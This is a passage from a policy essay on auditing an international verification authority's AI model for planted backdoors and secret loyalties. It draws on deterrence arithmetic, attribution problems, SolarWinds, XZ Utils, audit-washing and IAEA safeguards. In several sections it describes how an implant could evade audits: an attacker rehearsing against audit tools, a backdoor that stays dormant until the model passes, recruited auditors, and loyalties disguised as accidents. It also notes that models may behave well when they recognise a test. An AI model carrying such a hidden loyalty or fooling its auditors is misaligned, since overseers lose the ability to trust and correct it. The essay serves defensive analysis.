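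These simulations depend on the model's assumptions, and a 5% higher cost is not directly comparable with a detection rate five percentage points higher. Still, the result for second-term mayors fits the case where nobody responds to an implant. In that case, the threshold is 90% and a slightly better audit changes very little.

No court can imprison a state, so what it loses if caught depends on whether other governments are willing to expel it, impose sanctions or retaliate, and they may have reasons not to. The engineer it recruits faces prosecution, at least while the police can reach him. Fear of prosecution can deter him even when the state is undeterred, and the state then has to pay more or find someone else.

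The size of the effects is also hard to apply to a state. Mayors and village heads could steal a little less, and an average reduction of 8% may consist of many such small adjustments. The member state, however, faces a yes-or-no decision about whether to have the backdoor planted. A threat that makes many officials slightly more honest might leave that decision unchanged, or might be just enough to reverse it. Unlike a village head in Java, a state also has intelligence services that can study an audit for months.

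In other respects a state may be easier to deter. It can lose far more than the value of one hidden building if exposure damages its trade and alliances. Several ministries may also have to agree to the operation, and any of them could object. A ministry that expects to bear the cost of sanctions has good reason to object, if the government has told it about the plan.

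## Attribution and response after an implant is found

If an auditor finds the file-number backdoor in the authority's model, the authority can switch the model off the same afternoon. Punishing anyone for the backdoor will take much longer, because the authority has to show that somebody planted it, identify who did, and persuade other governments to act. A state that expects any of these steps to fail has less to fear from the audit.

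### Accident or design

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended and came from the model's information about who had made it. If an auditor had found the authority's model consulting a foreign president's speeches in the same way, the auditor might well have called it sabotage.

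The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* mentions Grok as a possible case of loyalty that arose by accident in training. A model may learn to serve its company's chief executive if answers that suit that person tend to score well. Loyalty to one's creators is also a simple goal for a model that knows who they are, and it is common among the people and fictional characters in the training text.

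The essay warns that if accidental loyalties were frequent, planted ones could pass as accidents. If a model's preference for an employee of its developer looked like just another odd habit, it would justify a closer look at the model, but hardly at the employee. The evidence of planting is weaker still if the favoured person or country appears often in the training data. A mild preference for a large member state, whose officials' statements fill the news, could easily arise by accident. A special rule for one file number is much harder to explain as an accident.

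Signs of concealment make an accident less likely, so the essay treats a loyalty as more incriminating if it seems designed to escape notice. It discusses one possible excuse, that a researcher built a test model with a secret loyalty and its transcripts leaked into the real training data, and says this story probably would not survive scrutiny. Investigators could at least ask to see the test model and the project's records. But a capable model can learn by accident to behave well when it recognises a test, so good behaviour under examination does not prove that anyone taught it to hide.

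Better evidence usually lies outside the model. An attacker has to get something into the development process from outside, and the essay expects this to leave traces in access logs, training data, changes to the weights, and records of who changed which file. Faulty training involves no such intrusion. If auditors suspect a batch of training examples, they can train a small model with and without it and see whether the behaviour appears only when the batch is included. Even if it does, a contractor may have accidentally mislabelled the batch. The search may also fail, as when Anthropic could find no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

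Investigators may also be able to date direct tampering with the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record each copy's error rate, so crude damage to the weights shows up as a sudden jump. A careful edit would cause no jump, but investigators could still compare the saved copies to find which two it was made between. That would narrow the search to a period of perhaps a few days and the people who had access then.

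### Whom the model favours and who had access

The state that an implant helps is the obvious suspect, but a rival government could have planted that loyalty so that auditors would find it and the state would be expelled from the agreement.

Suppose the authority suspects states A and B equally, and then finds that the model favours B. If B were responsible, the chance of this finding would be 90%. If A were responsible, it would be 10%, because A would only occasionally try to frame B. The odds that B is responsible are then nine to one, a probability of 90%. If A would instead have framed B 45% of the time, the odds fall to two to one, or 67%. Nobody can measure how often governments would try this, and B will cite that uncertainty in its defence.

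How well someone hid the implant is another clue to who made it. A frame-up works only if the auditors find the implant, so someone framing B has a reason to make it easy to find. A crude loyalty that auditors find on the first day is therefore weaker evidence against B than one that takes them months to uncover, although intelligence services also make crude mistakes.

A narrow backdoor may reveal more than a broad loyalty. The file number belongs to one declaration, which gives an address. If inspectors find an undeclared data centre there, B can still claim that a rival planted the backdoor, but it cannot claim that the rival built the data centre.

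Hackers have already forged evidence about who carried out an attack. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to a North Korean group. The security company Kaspersky showed within weeks that someone had faked one of them. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with it.

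Evidence from the development process is harder to forge, because different people keep different parts of it. A forger would have to make the access logs match the building entry records, the saved copies of the model and the engineer's bank records. Stolen credentials can still make an innocent employee look guilty. An engineer who did plant the backdoor may not know who he was working for, since intelligence services sometimes pose as a company or another government when recruiting.

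The authority may therefore identify the engineer and still be unable to connect him to a state. Making that connection often takes intercepted messages or an informant, and the authority has no intelligence service. It would depend on members that have one, but some of them are rivals of the suspected state and most are unwilling to reveal how they got their information.

An implant that takes orders can also help auditors identify who controls it. The essay argues that a secretly loyal model may need to verify its principal's identity, and that defenders can exploit this by impersonating the principal. The auditors could run an isolated copy of the model, send it messages that appear to come from different governments, and see which ones it obeys. They could also keep the discovery quiet and watch for anyone who sends the password to the model in use. This second method would require the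 authority to leave a compromised model apparently in service, and an intruder could send the password through somebody else's account.

### What Iklé asked about detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, wrote about how to respond to arms-control violations while the superpowers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. He developed the argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", complaining that negotiators put great effort into discovering violations and little into what would happen next. A government that expected inspectors to catch it might still cheat if it thought it could discourage, evade or absorb the reaction.

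Forty years later, Roberts (2001) returned to the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé doubted that world opinion would do a violator lasting harm, because he thought people would soon forget the violation. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. He also foresaw that the injured country might not want to endanger other policies over a violation it could no longer undo.

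Iklé divided military responses into two types. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for instance when the injured country resumes its own tests. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. He thought restorative measures deterred poorly, and described the cheat's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

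Removing an implant is restorative in this sense. The authority gets back an honest model, and the state that planted the implant loses only what it spent on the operation and perhaps an insider. Using the earlier figures for a state that faces no response, deterring it would take a 90% chance of detection. To punish the state, the other members would have to be willing to lose the trade, chips or staff it provides. Iklé similarly warned that governments must show in advance that they will bear a greater defence burden and risk a sharper arms race.

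American officials later settled on a test for treaty verification that focuses on denying a cheat the gain from cheating. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009) recounts that Paul Nitze, who negotiated limits on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, called verification effective if it could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate danger.

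By this test, an audit does not have to catch every implant. If the member state needs 24 months to build its data centre, and the authority needs six months after a discovery to reopen the file, send inspectors and halt the work, the auditors have 18 months from the start of construction to find the backdoor. An annual audit falls within that period once or twice, depending on when work starts. If each audit has an independent 50% chance of finding the backdoor, the chance of finding it in time is 50% with one audit and 75% with two. Baker's addition suits a broad loyalty, which might slightly bias hundreds of assessments without deciding any one of them.

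The test depends on what counts as significant. Ford observes that material for 30 more bombs would not transform the position of a country that already has 200 or 300, while material for one or two would matter greatly in a country that has none. Similarly, one hidden data centre might be a nuisance under a generous limit on computing power but a disaster under a strict one. An authority that must find every hidden data centre would need much better audits to meet the same standard.

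### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

No government has publicly punished another for planting an implant in an AI model. The nearest precedents are supply-chain attacks on software that many organisations trust.

SolarWinds sells software that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders entered its systems in September 2019 and hid a backdoor in updates to its Orion product, which the company digitally signed and began sending out in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The intruders then broke into the networks of a much smaller number, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network, about 15 months after the intruders entered SolarWinds and nearly nine months after the affected updates first went out.

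In January 2021, American agencies said the operation was probably Russian. On 15 April the White House attributed it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The United States expelled ten Russian diplomats, imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks' purchases of new Russian government debt. It cited the hack, election interference and other conduct. Russia denied responsibility and expelled ten American diplomats.

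The group continued its attacks. In May 2021, Microsoft reported that the group had sent malicious emails to about 3,000 accounts at more than 150 organisations. In October, Microsoft said that the group had been attacking cloud service resellers since May and had broken into as many as 14. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that the group had read the email of some of Microsoft's senior executives.

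The discovery came too late by Nitze's standard, because the intruders had been reading their victims' files for months. The sanctions may have made Russia more careful, but they did not end similar operations. Governments also tend to treat spying as something they all do, but the authority's members might be angrier about a backdoor in the system that polices their agreement, especially members that had given something up to keep to the limit.

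XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work to it. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, pressed the program's overworked maintainer to share control, and by 2023 Jia Tan was issuing releases. A February 2024 release contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like ordinary test data.

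Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was not looking for a backdoor when he noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first doctored release. The backdoor had reached mostly test editions of Linux, and their suppliers withdrew it within days, so its author gained almost nothing from more than two years of work.

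The author seems to have suffered no other consequences. Many researchers suspect a state because of the patience and skill involved, but no government is known to have publicly accused one. Most of Jia Tan's changes carried a Chinese time-zone setting, a few carried an eastern European one, and the account was active on Chinese public holidays. Someone in eastern Europe may have been posing as Chinese and occasionally slipped, or someone may have planted the slips.

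The defenders of XZ Utils stopped the attacker from benefiting but found no one to punish. The United States named and punished the SVR, but only after it had collected much of what it wanted. Neither case gives a state much reason to think that exposure would ruin it. XZ Utils does give a state reason to worry that it could lose years of work because a stranger notices a slow login, and it cannot reduce that risk by studying the auditors' methods.

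Two attacks cannot show how often fear of exposure deters governments, because a government that drops such a plan does not announce it. Ten governments might have considered an operation like SolarWinds and nine given up out of fear, or only one might have considered it and not been afraid. The public record would contain one attack in both cases. Archives or defectors sometimes reveal abandoned plans decades later. Until then, the public mostly sees the states that went ahead, so a count of known attacks may make deterrence look weaker than it is. The count also leaves out any successful attacks that nobody has discovered, which would make deterrence look stronger than it is.

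### A powerful member as the suspect

Suppose the file number leads to a site in one of the authority's largest members, which pays a fifth of the authority's budget and makes many of the chips the other members buy. The authority's auditors should copy the model, its logs and its training data before they repair anything, because repairs could destroy evidence. The authority can then go back to reference weights from before the change, reassess every file the backdoor might have affected, and inspect the site. It can do all this without accusing anybody, though the member may try to keep the inspectors out.

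| Measure | What the authority has to establish | What the author loses |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model and reassess the files | The model has a hidden behaviour | The implant and its future use |
| Inspect the site that the backdoor protected | Which site it protected | The secrecy of the building |
| Remove suspected staff from the project | Who could have made the change | The insider |
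| Impose sanctions or expel the member | A government ordered the change | Trade, influence and its place in the agreement |

Prosecuting the insider could be difficult. Banerjee and Aarne note that American law on economic espionage clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Without proof of that, prosecutors would probably turn to the law against computer fraud, which nobody has tested on an employee who subverted a model using his authorized access. An official whom the member had lent to the authority might also have legal immunity or fly home before being charged.

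For the last measure in the table, the authority has to convince governments as well as investigators. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the judgement that a country has broken a treaty as essentially political, because the evidence nearly always leaves some uncertainty. Governments then decide separately how to respond. They can ask for an explanation, change their own forces or, in extreme cases, leave the treaty. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014) considers this response probably the weakest part of verification, and notes that some violations are honest mistakes. A state or developer suspected of planting an implant would surely say it was a mistake, and might cite Grok as a precedent.

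Other members may find that explanation convenient. Roberts writes that allies stopped trusting American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to prove its claims that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that disputing the evidence is often easier for a government than helping to punish the violator. Countries that a violation doesn't threaten have even less reason to take part. In the 1990s, Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

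The wish to protect an agreement can be a reason to keep quiet about violations. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to denounce violations or act on them because it wants to preserve the arms control process (NIPP, 2026). The authority's director would feel the same pressure, since expelling a member that makes chips might leave the agreement covering too few chips to be worth having.

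A government accused of a violation can also refuse to admit it or stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States raised its concerns about Russian compliance in meetings from 2013 onwards. Russia repeatedly denied any violation and deployed several battalions of the disputed missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, which freed both countries to build such missiles. Under Iklé's distinction, the withdrawal was closer to a restorative measure than to a punishment.

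Political reluctance to punish a state can greatly weaken the deterrent effect of a good audit. Suppose the authority has an 80% chance of convincing its members that the backdoor was deliberate, and then a 60% chance of convincing them who was behind it. If they would then agree on a serious response to a weak state 80% of the time, but to a powerful one only 20% of the time, the overall chance of punishment after detection is 38% for the weak state and 10% for the powerful one. With the earlier figures for gains and losses, the risk of detection would have to be about 35% to deter the weak state and 65% to deter the powerful one. The powerful state would probably also lose less from the same sanctions, so deterring it would require an even higher risk of detection.

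Members could make punishment more likely by agreeing on it before there is a suspect. A rule might automatically suspend a state's voting rights once a panel of investigators from several countries finds that state responsible to an agreed standard of proof. The panel would need access to the auditors' evidence and would have to publish enough of it to be believed, even though future attackers could learn from it something about how the audit works. The largest members would have to accept the rule while they could still refuse it. They may accept if they fear one another's implants more than they value the freedom to plant their own.

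## How trust in a clean audit can increase the danger

### What deterrence adds to a clean result

If the prospect of an audit deters most states, implants become rarer, and the authority has more reason to trust a model that passes. Suppose fear of an audit lowers the chance that its model contains an implant from 20% to 5%. The audit in the earlier example finds 60% of implants and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, so a clean result would leave a 2.2% chance of an implant. If the same audit had been a surprise and deterred nobody, a clean result would have left a 9.5% chance.

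This is the best case for using audits as assurance. An authority whose auditors miss four implants in ten could still be fairly confident in its model, because few states would have dared to tamper with it. Deterrence cuts the risk to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and the clean result then roughly halves the remaining risk.

The 5% estimate is hard to defend because it depends on what foreign governments have privately decided. The arithmetic also assumes that the auditors would catch 60% of the implants that remain after deterrence, which is unlikely, because deterrence stops the states that expect to be caught and leaves those that have found a way past the audit. If the auditors would miss every remaining implant, a clean result leaves the risk at 5.2%, slightly higher than before the audit, because the auditors have removed only clean models, which they flagged by mistake.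 An authority that multiplies the benefit of deterrence by the benefit of detection is partly counting the same implants twice.

### A state that knows its implant will pass

Now suppose the member state with the data centre has rehearsed against the auditors' tools and knows that its backdoor will pass. The audit does not deter it, so the risk stays at 20% before the audit and is about 21% after a clean result, but the authority still believes the risk is 2.2%.

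A mistaken belief causes harm only when someone acts on it. Here the authority lets the model close cases without human review and choose which sites to inspect, so an implant could now do five times as much damage. Expected harm is the probability of an implant multiplied by the model's power. The next table compares it with the expected harm if nobody audits the model and its power stays the same.

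| Situation | Risk of an implant | Model's power | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Audit deters most attempts, power unchanged | 2.2% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Audit deters most attempts, power raised | 2.2% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Audit deters most attempts but would miss all the rest, power raised | 5.2% | 5 | 1.3 |
| State knows its implant will pass, power raised | 20.8% | 5 | 5.2 |

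In the good case, the authority gets a much more powerful model and still halves the expected harm. In the worst case, the harm is about five times what it would have been if the authority had never ordered an audit. So if there is more than about a one in ten chance that the state can evade the audit, auditing the model and then expanding its power is more dangerous on average than doing neither.

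The table leaves out what the authority gains from a more powerful model, such as faster inspections and fewer overlooked sites. Those gains could justify some extra risk, but the authority would have to weigh them against a risk of 21% rather than the 2.2% it assumes.

### How reliance raises the value of an implant

The model's new powers also affect the state's decision whether to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to have stronger incentives to do so as governments rely more on AI systems. Their example is North Korea, which would have good reason to backdoor AI agents if it learned that the American government was using them to speed up its paperwork.

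The deterrence condition gives a rough size for this effect. In the earlier example, a 30% risk of detection was enough to deter a state that valued the implant at 100, paid 10 for it and faced a 50% chance of losing 400 if someone found it. If the authority comes to rely on the model so heavily that the implant is worth 1,000, the threshold becomes

(1,000 − 10) / (1,000 + 0.5 × 400) = 990 / 1,200 = 82.5%

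An audit that finds 60% of implants deters the state comfortably at the first value but not at the second. It stops deterring the state once an implant is worth more than 325, so the authority can let the value roughly triple before it loses the protection its trust was based on. To deter the state at a value of 1,000 with the same audit, the other members would have to raise the loss they threaten from 400 to 1,300.

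This undermines even the good case, in which the audit deters the state. If five times the power makes an implant worth five times as much, the detection rate needed for deterrence rises to 70%, and an audit that detects 60% of implants is no longer enough. The risk of an implant returns to 20% before the audit and is 9.5% after a clean result. With five times the power, expected harm is 2.4 times what it would be with no audit. The authority's reliance on the audit was reasonable when it decided to give the model more power, but that decision removed the deterrence that justified the reliance.

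If the authority announces that a model will receive new powers once it passes an audit, a state deciding whether to tamper with the model will consider the value of those powers before the model has them. The state then has a reason to build an implant that does nothing until the model has passed.

### From "none found" to "none present"

Even a careful audit can create false confidence. The auditors might report that they tested 10,000 files, examined the weights and the post-training data, and found no implant. The authority's press office shortens this to "auditors found no tampering". A minister who wants her parliament to accept an unwelcome inspection then says that independent experts have confirmed the model is clean. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and the officials who vote on the model's new powers may have heard only the minister's version.

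People already expect too much of financial auditors. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the professional accountancy body ACCA, surveyed 11,000 members of the public. The Accountant, a trade publication, reports that 34% expected auditors to always detect and report any fraud, and 55% believed that auditors could prevent company failures. Only 25% of the British respondents could correctly say what an auditor's role is. Governments would be better informed than the public, but they have hardly seen a model audit, whereas they have had more than a century to get used to company audits.

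In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, offers an explanation of why institutions value audits that may find little. He describes how auditing has grown rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He traces this growth to political demands rather than to proof that audits work, and in the book's subtitle he calls audits "rituals of verification". Auditors, he argues, often check an organisation's records and controls instead of the work itself, and much of what they produce is comfort. The authority's auditors could confirm that two people approved every change to the data and that staff ran every prescribed test, even if the model had the file-number backdoor.

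Other writers call an audit "audit washing" when it lends credibility to a system that does not deserve it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits can create a "permission structure" around badly designed AI. It recounts that Google submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although court rulings suggested that the company had broken federal wiretapping law during the same period. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites a warning by Birhane and colleagues that powerful interests can use audits to look accountable without being so.

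A poor standard can have the same effect without anyone intending it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines auditing standards for probabilistic genotyping software, which helps forensic laboratories interpret DNA evidence. It argues that a standard contributes to audit washing when an audit can satisfy its wording without achieving what its drafters wanted. It also cites New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which a compliant audit may still assess bias incompletely. The authority's members could make the same mistake by agreeing that the model may close cases once it "has passed an audit". A cheap black-box audit would satisfy that clause as well as a thorough one would, and a director with a backlog of cases would have a strong incentive to order the cheap one.

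*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current approaches to AI audit standards can be actively harmful. It argues that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that external audits are better, provided credible standards exist. There is little basis yet for a standard on implants, because nobody has measured how often a complete audit catches an attacker who knows its methods.

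### How other safeguards lapse

Before the audit, the authority's staff may have reread a sample of the files that the model dismissed. After a clean result, rereading seems like a waste of time. Suppose rereading would expose half of all implants in use, and the audit independently catches 60% before use. Together they catch 80%. If the staff stop rereading, the figure falls to 60%, which is still better than the 50% from rereading alone. But if a state can evade the audit, stopping lowers the chance of exposing its implant from 50% to zero.

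Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, found similar dangers in plans to protect American nuclear sites with more guards after the attacks of September 2001. Norman (2004) summarises the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less*. People take more risks with a system they believe has become safer, and they check something less carefully when they know that others are also checking it. Norman's example of careless checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews.

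It is hard to say how much this would affect the authority. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that nobody had data on the strength of these effects. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, and the total rose far above Sagan's peak and never collapsed. He also noted that a larger force can have two people present at every critical task.

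Bunn's remedy was to measure the effect in exercises with mock attackers. The authority could similarly slip wrongly dismissed files into the pile that its staff reread, before and after a clean audit, and count how many they catch. Until it does, it has no basis for assuming that they are as vigilant after a clean audit as they were before it.

### Why auditors may not reopen a finding

An auditor who begins to doubt a clean result a year later has strong reasons to keep quiet. Reopening the audit means admitting a possible mistake and casting doubt on every case the model has closed since. The director who asked for the model's new powers will not welcome this, and may choose a different auditor next time.

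An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such pressures can distort an auditor's findings. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers changed the arrangement for two years to give auditors an incentive to report accurately. According to a University of Chicago summary of the same title, these auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, a drop of 23 percentage points. Their pollution readings were 50% to 70% higher than those of auditors under the old system.

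The plants then polluted less, and the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from penalties. Honest auditors therefore improved deterrence as well as the reports. The same reasoning suggests that if member states learn that the authority's auditors prefer not to find anything, its clean results will become worthless and its audits will stop deterring anyone.

But pollution is much easier to check than a hidden objective. The researchers could measure a chimney's emissions again and show that an auditor had misreported them. When auditors miss an implant, nobody may ever be able to show that they should have found it.

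### The auditors and their tools as targets

A state that cannot get an implant past the audit may try to recruit an auditor. This could be easier than designing a better implant, since the auditor only has to leave one suspicious transcript out of the report. If it succeeds, the state knows its implant will pass, however well the audit works against everyone else, and the authority is then in the last row of the table.

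The auditing software is an even more attractive target, because several audits may depend on it. Norman illustrates the danger with a DC-10 airliner whose backup hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, so one accident destroyed them all. Two audit firms that rely on the same doctored AI agent have the same weakness.

Auditors could also tamper with a model themselves. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the American think tank FAI, calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets a government check a model for hidden loyalties also lets it shape the model's behaviour. White-box auditors, who can read the weights, will find more, but they may also be able to copy the weights for a government that wants to practise on them. The authority can limit both risks by giving auditors a copy that they cannot alter or take away. *Frontier AI Auditing*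 (2026) asks for independent auditors and for somebody to oversee them, which would help, although a determined state could then try to recruit the overseers.

Some honest and competent auditors will still not look in the right place. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for FAI about the American government, argue that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours a foreign state or an AI company, but none to look for loyalty to itself. When they wrote, every institution in a position to evaluate the most advanced models was part of the executive branch, and its evaluations were classified. The executive branch also awards contracts to the developers, licenses exports of the chips they need and enforces competition law against them. They add that it might never have to ask for favourable treatment, because companies learn to anticipate what a regulator wants.

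The equivalent danger for the authority is a model loyal to the authority's own director or to the member that lends it most of its auditors. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that auditors who test for favouritism towards every government except their own would have almost no chance of detecting that loyalty, however well they test for the others. Rival members have more incentive to check for each other's names than a single government has to check for its own, so a mixed team would be less exposed to this problem than a national one.

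Dillingham and colleagues propose that Congress set up an evaluator outside the executive branch. They expect developers to cooperate, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could credibly reply that an audit would detect it. This reply works as a deterrent if the official believes it, but it greatly overstates what audits can detect. It would be bad if the company came to believe its own argument.

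### Why an international authority is the hard case

A company that trusts a compromised model may lose money and customers, but it can usually buy another model. If the authority trusts one, a state may secretly break the limit on computing power while every other member keeps to it. The other members cannot easily protect themselves by switching models, because the authority exists to give them a common judgement. A member could run its own model on the same files, but if the results differed, the others might see only a government disputing a decision it disliked.

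Banerjee and Aarne describe how dependence on one model could harm a single country. In their fictional scenario, Chinese intelligence tampers with a leading coding agent in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Researchers discover the tampering nine months later. Because nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, the government and companies have to treat every system updated in those months as compromised and rebuild it. If the authority's model were tampered with, it would likewise have to treat the rulings based on that model as compromised and redo them. States that had closed data centres because of the model's findings would want to know whether the tampering had affected those findings.

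In the scenario, at least, the victims can act as soon as they know. Removing the authority's model could be much harder once it helps to enforce the limit:

- The staff who used to sort the files by hand will have left, and inspectors will go where the model sends them, so evidence against it has to come from sites it did not choose.
- Replacing it will probably require a vote, in which the state that planted the implant can oppose the change on grounds of cost and find allies among states that simply like the model's rulings.
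- The governments most likely to allege tampering will be those that the model has ruled against, which gives everyone else a reason to discount the allegation.
- If the authority uses the model to help train or audit its successor, replacing the model may not remove the implant.

How long an implant lasts matters as much as the model's power. If a company has a 50% chance each year of replacing a compromised model, an implant lasts two years on average. If the authority has only a 5% chance each year, an implant lasts 20 years on average. If the authority's model is also five times as powerful, the implant does 50 times the harm.

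Entrenchment also weakens the threat of punishment. A model that helps decide which violations are serious, or drafts the case for sanctions, can protect the state that controls it. If this halves the chance of a response after detection, from 50% to 25%, the risk needed to deter the state at a value of 1,000 rises from 82.5% to 90%. The prospect of late discovery would also deter the state much less, since by then it might be able to block the response.

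No authority of this kind exists, so these are guesses about how one would behave. Governments do sometimes abandon systems they depend on, and a scandal might unite the members against the model within weeks. But the authority would have to decide how much power to give the model before it knew whether it could take that power back.

### Whether institutions would trust models anyway

Defenders of auditing can reply that institutions rely on AI without waiting for audits. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of American defence contracts for AI rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, and that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. In August 2025 the American government signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. Dillingham and colleagues say no independent body was auditing such models for hidden loyalty to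 the executive.

If the authority would make its model five times as powerful with or without an audit, expected harm on the table's scale is 5 without an audit and about the same with one that the state can evade. Expected harm falls to about 2.4 if the audit catches 60% of implants but deters nobody, and to about 0.5 if it also deters most attempts. In that case, refusing to audit would clearly be a mistake. The audit causes harm only by leading the authority to grant the model power it would otherwise have withheld.

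In an article for The Independent in the 1990s, Power wrote that rigorous external audits were needed to prevent fraud and waste, and that Britain's error was to let a narrow idea of audit displace other kinds of accountability. The experiment in Gujarat, where better incentives made the audits useful, also suggests improving audits rather than abolishing them.

The reply is persuasive for an office that already uses a commercial model to draft its letters. It is weaker for the authority, whose members would have to agree before a model could close cases or choose inspection sites. Some of them would probably refuse until they had some assurance that no rival controlled the model. A clean audit may persuade them to agree. The model would then have powers it would not have had without the audit, and an implant could use those powers to do harm.

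## Three inspection regimes and what their findings were worth

The authority is hypothetical, but governments have decades of experience inspecting other things that a state might secretly misuse. International inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. A centre in England searched telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei for weaknesses. An American standards body approved a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe an American intelligence agency had rigged. People who could not check these things themselves relied on the results, as the authority's members would rely on a clean audit of its model.

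### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual states. Most of these agreements follow a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 sets the aims of detecting any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time and deterring it "by the risk of early detection".

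The main method is bookkeeping. The state records how much uranium and plutonium enters and leaves each site, and inspectors check the records using their own measurements, seals and cameras. They report how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a significant quantity, roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency does not have to show what missing material was for, because the model safeguards agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown".

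Before 1991, deterrence was the less prominent of the two aims. An IAEA booklet describes the agency as an "objective international auditor" whose assurances reduce distrust between states, and says that deterrence matters in very few real cases, if any. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) noted that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted material than on deterring diversion.

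Iraq was then one of the states receiving that assurance. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors came about twice a year to check its declared material, mainly reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. They found the fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending billions of dollars on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not enter, and the main enrichment plants were at sites Iraq had never declared.

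The agency correctly stated that the fuel under its safeguards had stayed in peaceful use. Its statements did not cover the rest of the country, but a reader could easily take them to mean that Iraq had no weapons programme. INFCIRC/153 allowed special inspections beyond the usual places, but the agency had never used one to visit an undeclared site. The full programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere.

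The inspections may have deterred Iraq from taking the declared fuel during the 1980s. If so, they mostly pushed it towards sites that nobody inspected, much as an audit might push the member state towards its steelworks disguise. Any deterrence ended after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, because a government expecting a war had little reason to fear an inspection report the following spring. Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel and build one bomb within months. Inspectors who visited in November found all the fuel present because Iraq had not yet started processing it. Allied bombing stopped the work in January.

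### How the IAEA concludes that nothing is hidden

In March 1995 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that inspectors should verify that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. According to the IAEA (2013), its staff spent a year consulting member states about new legal powers, and the board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol has to tell the agency about activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also has to let inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces, where enrichment can leave microscopic traces.

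The protocol allows the agency to draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, the agency must have completed all its evaluations and found no indication of diversion or of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Its staff compare the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and published research. They raise any inconsistencies with the state, then decide whether anything left unexplained amounts to a safeguards concern. *Drawing safeguards conclusions* (IAEA) explains that this decision is a matter of the agency's judgement.

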